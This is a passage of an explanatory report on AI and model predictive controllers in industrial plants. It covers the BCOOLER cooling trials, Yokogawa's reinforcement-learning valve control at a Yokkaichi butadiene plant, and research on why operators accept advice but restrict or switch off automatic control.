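Another difficulty was that the historical data contained few examples of alternative actions, because the conventional rules nearly always responded in the same way. Early versions of the neural networks predicted energy use quite well but ignored BCOOLER's possible actions, which made them useless for choosing between them. The developers wrote tests based on known relationships, such as the extra energy that two chillers use when one would be enough. They eventually trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the conventional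 controller had produced about ten times as much.

BCOOLER had little time to learn, because a site produced around 300 data points a day and the facility manager expected it to match the conventional rules within a few weeks. The developers used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. They also did not let BCOOLER control the order in which chillers took turns running, which affects wear over several weeks.

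BCOOLER learned to set one chiller to 47 °F, although the water in the shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). Because of a faulty sensor, the temperature read 2 °F higher at the chiller than at the pipe. A setting of 47 °F therefore produced water at 45 °F by the pipe's sensor, while a setting of 45 °F would have made it colder than necessary. An operator who compared the setting with the limit could reasonably have thought that the controller was breaking a rule.

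The conventional rules applied by default, and AI control began only when an operator of the building management system turned a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by too much or failed to produce an action. The developers and Trane could also disable it if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to turn the switch again before AI control could resume. Luo and colleagues did not report how often anyone disabled it for that reason, nor did they measure changes in the staff's workload.

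### Two valves on a butadiene column

The work at Yokogawa's customer was different because operators already controlled part of the process by hand. The plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR Corporation when the project began and became part of ENEOS Materials in April 2022.

A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, because fluctuations could spoil the product. They also wanted to use as much waste heat as possible, so the column would need less steam. Two valves affected both goals, and weather changes kept upsetting the balance. The plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate the valves with the basic control system and with advanced process control.

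Operators therefore adjusted the valves around the clock, working out how each change would affect the liquid level, and often intervened after a disturbance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, members of the production team recalled a heavy workload and said that "everyone wanted to automate this". They also said that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time.

The proposal for AI control nevertheless came from Yokogawa, which wanted to prove that its AI could directly control a plant. In 2020 Keiichiro Kobuchi, who works for the company's digital business, was looking for a plant in which to test a reinforcement learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). He approached Masataka Masutani, a production engineering manager at the plant's owner. The two had worked together to help write government guidelines on the reliability of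 AI in plant safety. Masutani and his colleagues immediately thought of the butadiene unit, where the production team had a job it wanted to stop doing by hand.

### Yokogawa's three steps

The companies prepared for direct control in three steps:

1. **Training in simulation.** Engineers built a model of the plant from its design information, and FKDPP learned to control the valves on the simulator.
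2. **Testing with operators.** The companies evaluated and refined the controller with the plant's data and staff knowledge. The AI proposed valve positions, and operators entered them into the control system by hand.
3. **Connecting the AI to the plant.** Engineers linked the AI to the control system, kept the existing interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) and other safety functions, and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

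In the second step, the AI worked in advisory mode. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies checked past data for stability and looked at what the controller would have done when problems occurred. With live data, they checked whether control was stable and the product met its specification. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions.

In that last check, the operators could catch mistakes the simulator missed, such as a valve movement that an experienced person knows will cause trouble in heavy rain. They could also wrongly reject a good but unfamiliar action. Yokogawa did not publish how many proposals the operators questioned or refused, or whether the developers changed the controller in response, so it's hard to tell how much influence the operators had over the final design.

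### The 35-day run and routine use

The AI controlled the valves, which the plant had not previously automated, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 840 hours. Yokogawa reported that the product met its standards throughout, despite rain and snow, and that operators essentially only had to monitor.

In a later interview, a member of the production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. When the interviewer asked whether there had been concerns about AI control, one reply was "We had no worries at all", because the plant had safety equipment and the team could return to normal operation.

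These answers may differ because a manager can take comfort in a fallback that exists on paper, while the operator on shift has to decide when to use it. The phone calls also raise the question of whether operators could stop the AI on their own authority. If they could, they had no formal need to ask, though they may have wanted advice or worried about ruining a public demonstration. It is unclear from the interview what the team member told them or whether anyone did stop the AI. The team said that operators now feel comfortable with the AI and can learn from its unusual valve movements.

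After a maintenance shutdown, the AI resumed control and kept it for almost a year before Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. The controller had worked through both winter and summer, when outdoor temperatures differed by about 40 °C, and operators no longer had to enter valve positions. Steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control, but according to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's use.

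Yokogawa has given conflicting accounts of what happened to the control model at the shutdown. The 2023 announcement cited the shutdown as evidence of the model's robustness, because the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. The customer interview describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* also reports that the companies used the shutdown to refine the model. The original might also have worked, but a year of success with a revised model is weaker evidence of robustness than a year with the original would have been.

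The AI is now a routine part of operations. It keeps within 5 per cent of the target level. The team would like to reduce that to about 2 per cent and expects this to lighten the operators' workload further. Direct control evidently removed the manual valve adjustments but not all the work of looking after the column.

### From one column to a standard product

Yokogawa soon began to sell the technology more widely. In February 2023 it introduced FKDPP as a service for separate industrial controllers, and in 2025 it announced that several AI control agents had gone into service at a major gas facility run by Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

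Yokogawa then built AI into CENTUM, the family of main control systems that the Yokkaichi plant used during its trial. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese release of 17 November, announced a version that supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard. Sales began on 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary, adds that the AI runs in the same controllers as ordinary feedback loops and that operators monitor it from their usual screens.

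This could make direct control easier to install, since a plant would no longer need a separate system for it. It might also make the AI seem more ordinary than it is. Operators can predict how a PID loop will respond to an error, but the Yokkaichi controller surprised people who had run the same valves for years. A standard function still needs a model of the particular process, and we can't tell from its inclusion in a product how many plants have turned it on.

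### What prompted each move

The three groups of staff had different reasons to accept direct control, because they had been doing different work beforehand.

| | Control before the move | Who pushed for it | Effect on staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI recommendations that operators implemented | Operators asked about avoiding manual implementation; Google developed direct control | Removed the task of entering recommendations |
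| Commercial buildings | Automatic rules | DeepMind, Google and Trane wanted to save energy | Added the task of specifying constraints; other effects not reported |
| Yokkaichi | Operators adjusting two valves by hand | Yokogawa proposed the trial; the plant chose the valves | Removed most manual adjustments |

At Google, the advisory system created much of the work that operators wanted to avoid. Conventional controls can run a cooling plant without a person approving every change, but operators must constantly attend to a stream of recommendations. Direct control gave them the savings without that extra work. At Yokkaichi, the tedious job existed before the AI, and the shortage of experienced staff gave managers another reason to automate it. Masutani mentioned ageing personnel and a lack of replacements.

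Staff in the building trials made no comparable demand, at least in the published account. Automatic rules were already doing the work, so operators had nothing to gain from the end of manual control. The trials are therefore useful for judging how much energy AI saves, but less useful for learning why people would want AI control.

Nobody in these three cases compared direct control with the same AI's advice under matched conditions. Luo and colleagues compared AI with rules, and Yokogawa compared it with manual operation. Google had an advisory system and a direct one, but changed the measurements along with the mode of control. A fairer test would alternate the two modes daily, with the same model and operating limits, and record energy use and operators' workload. Without such a test, the evidence that direct control saves work is stronger than the evidence that it saves more energy than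 advice does.

A successful trial may also make staff want more AI control. After the Yokkaichi trial, a member of the production team ran an AI workshop for younger colleagues and asked which other parts of the plant they would like FKDPP to control. They suggested many more than the team member had expected.

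## Why an operator may accept advice and refuse automatic control

Google's operators asked whether they could have the energy savings without implementing the AI's recommendations by hand, and the production team at Yokkaichi was glad to hand over two valves. Other operators have refused automatic control. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions some who rejected automatic controllers in paper mills, a case that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988. Distrust alone cannot explain why an operator would follow an AI system's advice every day but refuse to let it act, because following the advice already requires some trust.

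### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Self-confidence is an operator's expectation of how well they would do the job by hand. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching a controller on, following its recommendations or overriding it.

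How much an operator relies on a controller can differ from how much they trust it. During an upset, an operator may leave a controller in automatic despite distrusting it, because nobody has time to do its work by hand. Another may trust the controller completely but run the column manually to stay in practice. Israelsen (2017), in the survey *I can assure you … that it's going to be all right*, similarly separates trust from the behaviour it influences, because a designer may change a user's trust without being able to make the user act on it.

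If a controller runs in automatic 95 per cent of the time, its operators rely on it. Someone reading the plant's records can't tell from that figure whether the operators trust the controller or would let it control anything else.

### The pasteurisation experiments

The best-known experiments on trust in process control used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Pasteurisation has to heat a liquid enough to kill harmful bacteria without spoiling it, so the operator must balance flow against heat. Participants could switch each of three parts of the plant between automatic and manual control.

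Lee (1992) reported four experiments with this simulator in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Lee and Neville Moray, who supervised the work at the University of Illinois, published the main results in papers in 1992 and 1994. The operators were students who had learned to run the simulator. As the experiment went on, they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and the simulator recorded which type of control they used.

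In the first experiment, Lee introduced both brief and continuous faults. A fault changed trust gradually, over several trials. An operator who refuses automatic control could therefore be reacting to a fault that engineers have already fixed.

The second experiment tested whether trust and self-confidence together could predict when people would use the automatic controllers. The model that Lee and Moray published can be written in simplified notation as:

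A_t = φA_(t−1) + β(T_t − S_t) + γB + ε_t

Here A_t is a participant's use of automatic control in trial t, T_t is trust, S_t is self-confidence, B is the participant's lasting bias for or against automation, and ε_t is the unexplained remainder. The model explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched the participants' general attitudes to automation.

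The important term is T − S, the difference between trust and self-confidence. Suppose an expert rates the controller 8 out of 10 and their own manual control 9, while a novice rates the controller 5 and their own control 3. Habit and bias aside, the model predicts that the novice will use automatic control more, despite trusting it less. Pak and Rovira (2017) summarise the finding in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*: people often do not use automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

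Trust minus self-confidence clearly helped to predict use, but it did not explain 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance by itself. Those percentages are for a model that also includes the previous trial's use and each person's bias. People tend to carry on as before, so a model that includes their last choice will predict the next one fairly well even if trust has little effect.

In two experiments with a similar plant, published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Participants used the automation they trusted and controlled the rest manually. In a real control room, operators could lose trust in an AI system because a valve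 twitches, even if the twitching is harmless and production remains excellent.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's study and classifies it as failed. The results differed mostly on how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. In the 2021 replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and the student participants used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original participants. Neither difference refutes the link between trust and use, but the first is a good reason not to base operator training on the three stages.

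The effect of self-confidence on reliance is more doubtful. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave people a detection task and an alarm system that was either better or worse at it than they were. Trust predicted how much they relied on the system, but self-confidence had no effect. Participants with the better system had about as much confidence in themselves as trust in the system, even though they were significantly less accurate than it was. Feedback on performance led them to rely on it more. But people also relied on the worse system, even when they received feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that participants treated the alarm system as a teammate and never settled who was responsible for what.

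The conflict may come partly from the different choices participants faced. The pasteurisation participants decided whether to hand a job over, while Wiczorek and Meyer's decided how much weight to give an aid that was always present. Patton (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. When people can turn automation on and off, a small body of research suggests that a combination of trust and self-confidence affects their choice, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. If that is right, self-confidence should matter more to an operator deciding whether to allow direct control than to one reading a recommendation.

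None of these experiments tested that comparison, though. The pasteurisation plant offered automatic and manual control but no advisory mode.

### Why direct control requires more trust than advice

The operator is responsible for the process even when an AI system controls it. A bad recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it, so an operator who misjudges the system's reliability can still catch its mistakes one at a time. Under automatic control, a bad action may do harm before anyone notices it. An operator can therefore consider an AI system good enough to give advice but not to control the process.

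A small calculation makes this exact. Let:

- p be the chance that a recommendation is bad;
- L be the cost of a bad recommendation that takes full effect;
- q be the chance that the operator catches it before acting;
- r be the chance that an operator or a safeguard reverses a bad automatic action in time;
- c be the cost of handling each recommendation, which is mostly the operator's time.

In advisory mode, every recommendation costs c to handle, and the bad ones that slip past the operator cost p(1 − q)L on average. Direct control has no handling cost, but bad actions that nobody reverses in time cost p(1 − r)L. Direct control is therefore better when:

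c > pL(q − r)

The value of having an operator check a recommendation is the probability that the recommendation is bad, times the loss it would cause, times the extra share of such losses the check prevents. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is bad and a bad one costs €50,000. The operator catches 80 per cent of bad recommendations beforehand, while under automatic control 50 per cent of bad actions are reversed in time. The check therefore prevents an extra 30 per cent of the losses and is worth 0.001 × €50,000 × 0.3, or €15. If it costs €2 of the operator's time, it is worth keeping. If tighter operating limits and other safeguards cut the possible loss to €2,000, the check is worth only €0.60, and the plant would do better without it.

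Adding the gain from good recommendations shows why refusing direct control need not mean that an operator thinks badly of the AI system. If each good recommendation earns €30, the average results per recommendation are:

| | Bad action costs €50,000 | Bad action costs €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | €17.97 | €27.57 |
| Direct control | €4.97 | €28.97 |

In the first column, direct control makes money, and an operator who had no other choice should accept it. But advice makes €13 more.

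When the possible loss is €50,000, advice is worth having as long as fewer than about one recommendation in 360 is bad. Direct control is better than advice only if fewer than one in 7,500 is bad. An operator who believes the true rate lies between those two figures has good reason to accept the advice and refuse automatic control.

It also takes much longer to establish the lower error rate. If errors are independent, 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in n requires about 3n decisions without an error. A system that makes a decision every five minutes could pass the test for advice in just under four days. The test for direct control would take 78 days, and even then the system might make errors when the plant encountered a new kind of weather or feed.

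The result depends heavily on how well the operator checks. If the operator catches only 52 per cent of bad recommendations, the €15 check is worth €1, less than the value of the time it takes. An operator who overestimates their own ability to spot mistakes will keep a check that isn't worth having. Self-confidence could therefore lead an operator to refuse automatic control even when they have an accurate view of the AI system.

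The formula also assumes that a mistake the operator has approved can't be undone, which is too strict for a slow process. If approved mistakes are as likely to be reversed as automatic ones, direct control is better only when c > pLq(1 − r). The check is then worth €20 in the first example and €0.80 in the second, so neither conclusion changes. In practice, the value of the check probably lies between these figures and the original ones, because an operator who has just approved a change may be slower to suspect it.

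Direct control suits frequent small adjustments, because the work of handling them adds up while each check prevents little harm. This fits the request from Google's operators. Advice is better for a rare move that could spoil a tank of product. Both kinds of move can occur on the same column during the same shift.

### Blame, pride and rejected good advice

The calculation counts the plant's money, and operators have other things to consider. It also assumes that they never reject a good recommendation. If they reject a fraction f of the good ones, each worth b, direct control is better when:

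c + f(1 − p)b > pL(q − r)

With a gain of €30 and a possible loss of €50,000, operators would have to reject about 43 per cent of the good recommendations before direct control became the better option. With a possible loss of €2,000, direct control is better even if operators accept every good recommendation, and each one they reject adds to its advantage.

The risk of blame can give the operator very different incentives from the company's. The company receives the €30 each time, while the operator may receive nothing for a smooth shift and face an investigation after a bad one. Refusing automatic control can therefore be sensible for the operator even when it costs the plant money. But accepting advice can also expose the operator to blame. Approving a bad recommendation leaves a record of the approval, whereas after a bad automatic action, investigators may ask why nobody intervened.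 Which is worse for the operator depends on how the plant investigates incidents, and managers can change that without changing the software.

Some operators may fear for their jobs, or not want to lose work they are proud of doing well. Evidence from air traffic control suggests that the second concern depends on which tasks the machine takes. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, found that controllers valued automation that was easy to use, removed boring and standardised tasks, and kept them mentally challenged. By those criteria, operators could easily give up adjusting two valves around the clock, but probably not bringing a difficult column back from an upset. An AI system that took over the interesting work and left people to watch the screen would not keep them mentally challenged.

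Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, attribute people's preference for human decisions over algorithmic ones partly to a desire for agency and partly to a belief that certain experts have knowledge an algorithm is unlikely to have. For plant operators, that belief is sometimes correct. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer quoted in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, described an operator who found that a belt had broken on an overhead cooler. The operator knew that the advanced process control system, which had no measurement of the belt, would react to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. They adjusted its model to hold the feed steady and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes.

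### Turning off what nobody can explain

An operator's responsibility for safety can also include a duty to turn a system off. Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing in 2026 that when nobody can explain what a system is doing, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator has to keep the plant running safely. Ashcraft was discussing AI advisers, and the remark is one experienced specialist's view of the operator's duty, not evidence of how often operators act on it.

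Is this a good rule? An action that an experienced operator cannot explain is more likely than average to be wrong. Suppose that operators can explain 95 per cent of good actions and only 20 per cent of bad ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, then among the unexplained actions the share is:

(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.016

About 1.6 per cent of the unexplained actions are bad, nearly 16 times the overall rate. With the earlier figures, letting an unexplained action stand would lose an average of €394 from uncorrected mistakes and gain about €30, so the operator should stop it even though it is probably good. If safeguards limit the loss to €2,000, the average loss falls to about €16, which is less than the gain, so stopping the action wastes money.

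Ashcraft's rule therefore makes sense for actions that could do serious damage, even though operators who follow it will usually stop something harmless. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, for example, could not have known in advance that the valve movements they had not thought of would turn out to be useful. For small reversible changes, an operator can reasonably let a puzzling action run and watch what happens. Operators may also have milder options than turning the system off, such as clamping it.

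Explanations don't always make people more willing to accept a recommendation, though Ashcraft hopes AI systems will explain themselves better. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion company, whose product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each shop. Some received recommendations from an algorithm they could interpret, and others from one they couldn't. They resisted the interpretable algorithm more. Inspecting its workings gave them reasons to overrule it, while those with the opaque algorithm knew that colleagues had developed and tested it.

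The allocators were professionals doing their normal work, which makes the result more relevant than most laboratory studies. But a badly stocked shop poses no physical danger, and the allocators had no duty to shut the algorithm down. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how explanations affect whether people follow advice than about whether operators would accept direct control from a system they cannot explain. It also doesn't show whether the extra overruling was a mistake. If an explanation helps operators catch bad recommendations, q rises and the check becomes more valuable.

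### Algorithms that advise and algorithms that act

Psychologists study a broader reluctance called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm aversion*, from the research institute bidt, traces the term to a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants predicted how applicants would do on an MBA programme. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human judgement, even though the algorithm was considerably more accurate overall. This resembles Muir and Moray's finding that any sign of incompetence reduced trust.

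*Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) reviews 84 experiments from 29 publications and identifies an algorithm's agency as one of the factors that influence aversion. It contrasts advisory algorithms, which leave the decision to a person, with "performative" ones, which carry out the task themselves. People tend to be more averse to performative algorithms, and bidt also concludes that greater autonomy can deepen aversion.

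This gives the argument about operators only moderate support. A review mostly compares different experiments, and those in which the algorithm acts may also involve more personal or more serious decisions. Jussupow and colleagues also define aversion as a *biased* assessment. An operator who refuses direct control because an unchecked mistake could cost €50,000 may not be biased, even if the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the operator.

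A second difficulty is that researchers have measured several preferences under one name. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, sort the research into four kinds of decision, depending on whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination. In many experiments, people choose between an algorithm and a human expert, whereas an operator usually chooses between the algorithm and themselves.

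*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments in which Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that lay people making estimates and forecasts were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened in an experiment with 403 participants when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Someone could therefore prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still prefer their own judgement to both.

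In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) tested more directly how much people value control. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, either of which might give advice for them to approve or make a decision that took effect automatically. This resembles the difference between consent and direct control in a plant. The experiments also varied how good the outcome would be. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), and the table gives the average shift towards the algorithm when it offered more control or a better outcome.

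| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm offers approval rather than automatic action | Algorithm offers the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 0.50 | 2.40 (21% return rather than 3%) |
| Investment of a real £1 | 210 | No significant effect | 2.04 (21% return rather than 3%) |
| Imagined dating service | 210 | 1.70 | 1.30 (95% accuracy rather than 75%) |

In the investment experiments, people cared much more about the return than about having the final say, and control had no significant effect when real money was at stake. In dating, control mattered more than accuracy.

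Schaap and Bosse suggest that dating is more subjective than share trading and more closely tied to a person's identity. Another possible explanation follows from the inequality. Most people cannot tell whether a one-minute share trade will make money, so q was low and their approval would catch few bad trades. They also could not lose more than £1. But people are quite good at judging whether they would like to go out with somebody, so q could be high for the dates. Nobody designed the experiments to test this, so it is only a plausible reading. If it is correct, an experienced operator is in some respects more like the person choosing a date than the small investor, because the operator knows the process well and a mistake can be expensive.

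People also wanted control over the human experts. In the dating experiment, a human who asked for approval scored 1.69 points higher than one who didn't, and the gain for the algorithm was almost exactly the same. This strongly suggests that reluctance to give up the final say has little to do with whether a machine is making the decision. Many operators would presumably also object if a skilled colleague in another building moved their valves without asking.

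### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

Air traffic controllers are a closer comparison, because they are trained professionals who monitor a continuous process and are responsible for its safety. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, asked 16 of them to resolve simulated conflicts between aircraft with an automated adviser. Controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster when the advice matched their own way of solving the problem.

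Some of the matching advice replayed the controllers' own earlier solutions, although they believed a machine had produced it. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that controllers rejected 61 of 256 such replays, or 23.8 per cent.

Mild inconsistency could explain why the controllers rejected replays of their own decisions, even though the rejections look like prejudice against machines. Suppose a controller sends the first aircraft behind the second 86 per cent of the time and does the reverse otherwise. Two independent choices by that controller will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 per cent, of the time. If the controller rejects any advice that differs from their current choice, this inconsistency is enough to produce the whole result.

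In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed this up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same disguised conflict four times. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of the researchers' four definitions of "the same way", and the other four did so at least three times. The definition mattered because a controller could always send the same aircraft in front but vary which one to turn. An advisory system built on the wrong definition might have offered controllers "their own" solution in a form they did not recognise.

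Westin and colleagues tested five experienced controllers for bias against machines by labelling some advice as human and some as machine-generated. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so the label could have had little effect on acceptance. They rated the solutions labelled human as slightly safer and more like their own, even though the solutions were identical. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. The experiment did not establish a bias against machines, but it was far too small to rule one out.

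The trainees tested two displays and strongly preferred the one that made the reasons for a solution easier to see, but they accepted the same share of recommendations with both. Across the two displays, they accepted 14 of 18 recommendations that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Controllers had to approve all this advice, so the experiments do not show how they would have reacted if the machine had turned the aircraft itself. The most useful finding for a plant is that skilled people disagree with sound solutions for ordinary reasons, including having a different one in mind. An operator who rejects a recommendation to raise a column's temperature may have been about to add reflux instead. Under direct control, that operator would have to watch the plant follow a different plan all day, even if both plans were good.

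### How far the experiments apply to plant operators

Most participants in the aversion experiments were lay people making a few unfamiliar, often hypothetical decisions. Operators work with the same equipment for years, see the results of their decisions and can be disciplined for them. The effect sizes are therefore unlikely to carry over to operators, and the dating experiment is a poor basis for predicting how many of them will refuse direct control.

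Expertise may make people less receptive to algorithms. In Logg's research, 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 lay people did, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes aversion as often stronger among experts in a field. But according to *Measurement in AI Policy*, the security professionals heavily discounted *any* advice, so their behaviour looks more like self-confidence than dislike of algorithms. Among the Swedish controllers, experienced staff accepted more recommendations (95 per cent) than trainees did (72 per cent). These groups were tiny and did different versions of the experiment, but their results still cast doubt on a simple rule that experts resist algorithmic advice.

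Process control experiments are closer to plant work, even when the participants are students. *The dynamics of trust* describes two such experiments, in which people shared control of a simulated process with either automation or a human partner. In the first, trust influenced how people divided the work with both kinds of partner, but less strongly when the partner was human. Operators may therefore need more evidence before handing a task to a machine than to a colleague, or may take it back sooner after a mistake.

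The reasons behind people's choices probably carry over to real plants better than the percentages do. Visible mistakes reduce trust, people compare a machine with their own ability, and they want the final say most when they think they can use it well. All three should apply to a distillation column operator. The experiments provide the least evidence about responsibility, which is harder to study in a laboratory because a student cannot be held accountable for a simulated explosion. In a real plant, responsibility may be the strongest reason for refusing automatic control.

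Westin and colleagues describe a paradox in introducing automation, in which controllers may not trust a machine until they have used it, and may not use it until they trust it. Advisory mode partly resolves this, because operators can compare hundreds of recommendations with their own judgement before any of them takes effect. They learn how often the AI system is wrong and how often they catch its errors, but not how quickly they would notice and reverse a bad automatic action, since the system has not yet taken any. For that reason, an operator could reasonably hesitate over direct control even after a year of excellent advice.

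## How refinery and chemical operators restrict automatic controllers

Operators were deciding how much freedom to give automatic controllers long before current AI systems existed. Their decades of experience with model predictive control (MPC) are the best field evidence of how operators use direct automatic control. The comparison with newer AI is imperfect because a learned controller may lack the explicit model and operator-adjustable limits that an MPC has.

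An operator who doesn't want the controller to run the process can switch it off and choose the set points by hand. The operator can also clamp the controller, which means moving its high and low limits so close together that it has little or no room to act. The plant's records show when a controller is off, but a clamped controller still counts as running.

### An optimiser with nothing left to optimise

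*Switching off* describes a refinery that called in Howard Boder, a consultant on advanced control, to look at the optimiser on its catalytic cracker. The operators had switched the optimiser off and left it off for quite a while. It sat above several controllers, which ran the reactor, the regenerator and a series of distillation columns.

The operators had also gradually clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could adjust. Many of the limits on product quality and other controlled variables were tight too. Nearly every basic controller was stuck against a limit, so the optimiser had no room to adjust the process and would have achieved almost nothing if switched back on. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in both refineries and petrochemical plants. He adds that operators sometimes cause a controller's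 poor performance without realising it.

This could happen without anyone intending it. For example, a controller might have ten independent variables to adjust, and after each upset an operator might halve the range of one of them, which seems a modest precaution. Each change halves the number of possible combinations of settings, so once all ten ranges have been halved, the controller has 1/2^10, or about 0.1 per cent, of the original combinations left.

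Clamping can also make a controller behave strangely. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) shows that tightening one limit can reverse the direction in which a controller moves another variable. In an invented example, a column takes two feeds, A and B. An extra tonne of A earns €100 and an extra tonne of B earns €300. The pump can deliver at most 3 more tonnes of B an hour, and the column has room for 5 more tonnes in total, so the controller adds 3 tonnes of B and 2 of A.

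Now an operator tightens the column's load limit, leaving room for only 2 more tonnes. The operator probably expects the controller to add less of both feeds. But B is worth more, so the controller still adds 3 tonnes of it and makes room by cutting A by 1 tonne. This is the most profitable response, but it looks like a malfunction, so the operator may well switch the controller off. The cause is much harder to trace on a real unit. For example, the cracker controller at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, where one of Elnawawi's co-authors works, has 44 manipulated and disturbance variables and 64 controlled ones.

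### Uptime and useful control

Plants often judge a controller by its uptime, the share of time it is switched on. Dhaliwal warns in *Making APC Work* that a controller can be online and still deliver little benefit.

For example, operators might normally run a column at 84 °C when the best temperature is 88 °C, and each extra degree might save 1 per cent of the steam. If they set the controller's upper limit at 85 °C, the plant saves 1 per cent of the steam instead of 4 per cent.

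| | Uptime | Average steam saving | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to reach 88 °C, always on | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Clamped at 85 °C, always on | 100% | 1% | 25% |
| Free to reach 88 °C, off 40% of the time | 60% | 2.4% | 60% |

The clamped controller has perfect uptime but delivers a quarter of the benefit. The controller that operators keep switching off saves more than twice as much steam, although it looks much worse in a monthly report. A manager who sets an uptime target could even encourage clamping, because operators can then meet the target while running the column much as before.

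The loss from a tight limit also changes with conditions. If the best temperature on a hot day is 85 °C, the limit causes no loss that day. The loss returns when the weather cools, and the operator's screen may show no sign of it.

Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, built a tool to find which operator-set limits cost money. Working with the Slovak company Slovnaft, they tested it on 48 hours of data from a distillation column in a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. The column's controller handles 47 variables. For each hour, the tool solves the controller's optimisation problem with the operators' limits in place. It then restores one limit at a time to its value in the design documents, solves the problem again, and counts the difference as the loss from that limit.

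In the hour that Vargan and colleagues describe in detail, seven limits were holding the controller back. Four of them stood at their design values, so a variable pressed against its limit isn't proof that anyone has clamped it. Operators had tightened the other three:

| Limit | Design value | Operators' value | Loss per unit of tightening | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 20, high | 369 | 368 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
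| Variable 8, high | 326 | 316 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Variable 1, high | 195 | 191.5 | 93.2 | 326 |

The losses are in units of the controller's cost function, not euros. The tool ranks limits by loss per unit and lists variable 20 first, but restoring variable 8 to its design value would recover ten times as much.

According to Vargan and colleagues, operators usually tighten limits to steady part of the plant during a disturbance, and should restore them afterwards. Operators restored the limit on variable 20 after 12 hours, but the other two limits needed closer investigation. Two days of data from one column are not enough to show how often operators forget to restore limits, but they illustrate how a sensible precaution can become expensive when it is left in place out of habit. The tool cannot determine whether the precaution is still needed, because it treats the design value as the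 right one.

### How often controllers are off

The best-known figures are old. In an article from the early or mid-2000s, Oil & Gas Journal cited a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were on for an average of 86 per cent of the time, and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon that put the average at 77 per cent. It also gave estimates of what becomes of MPC applications:

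- 25 per cent fail within months of starting up;
- 40 per cent fail within about three years, for lack of support and monitoring;
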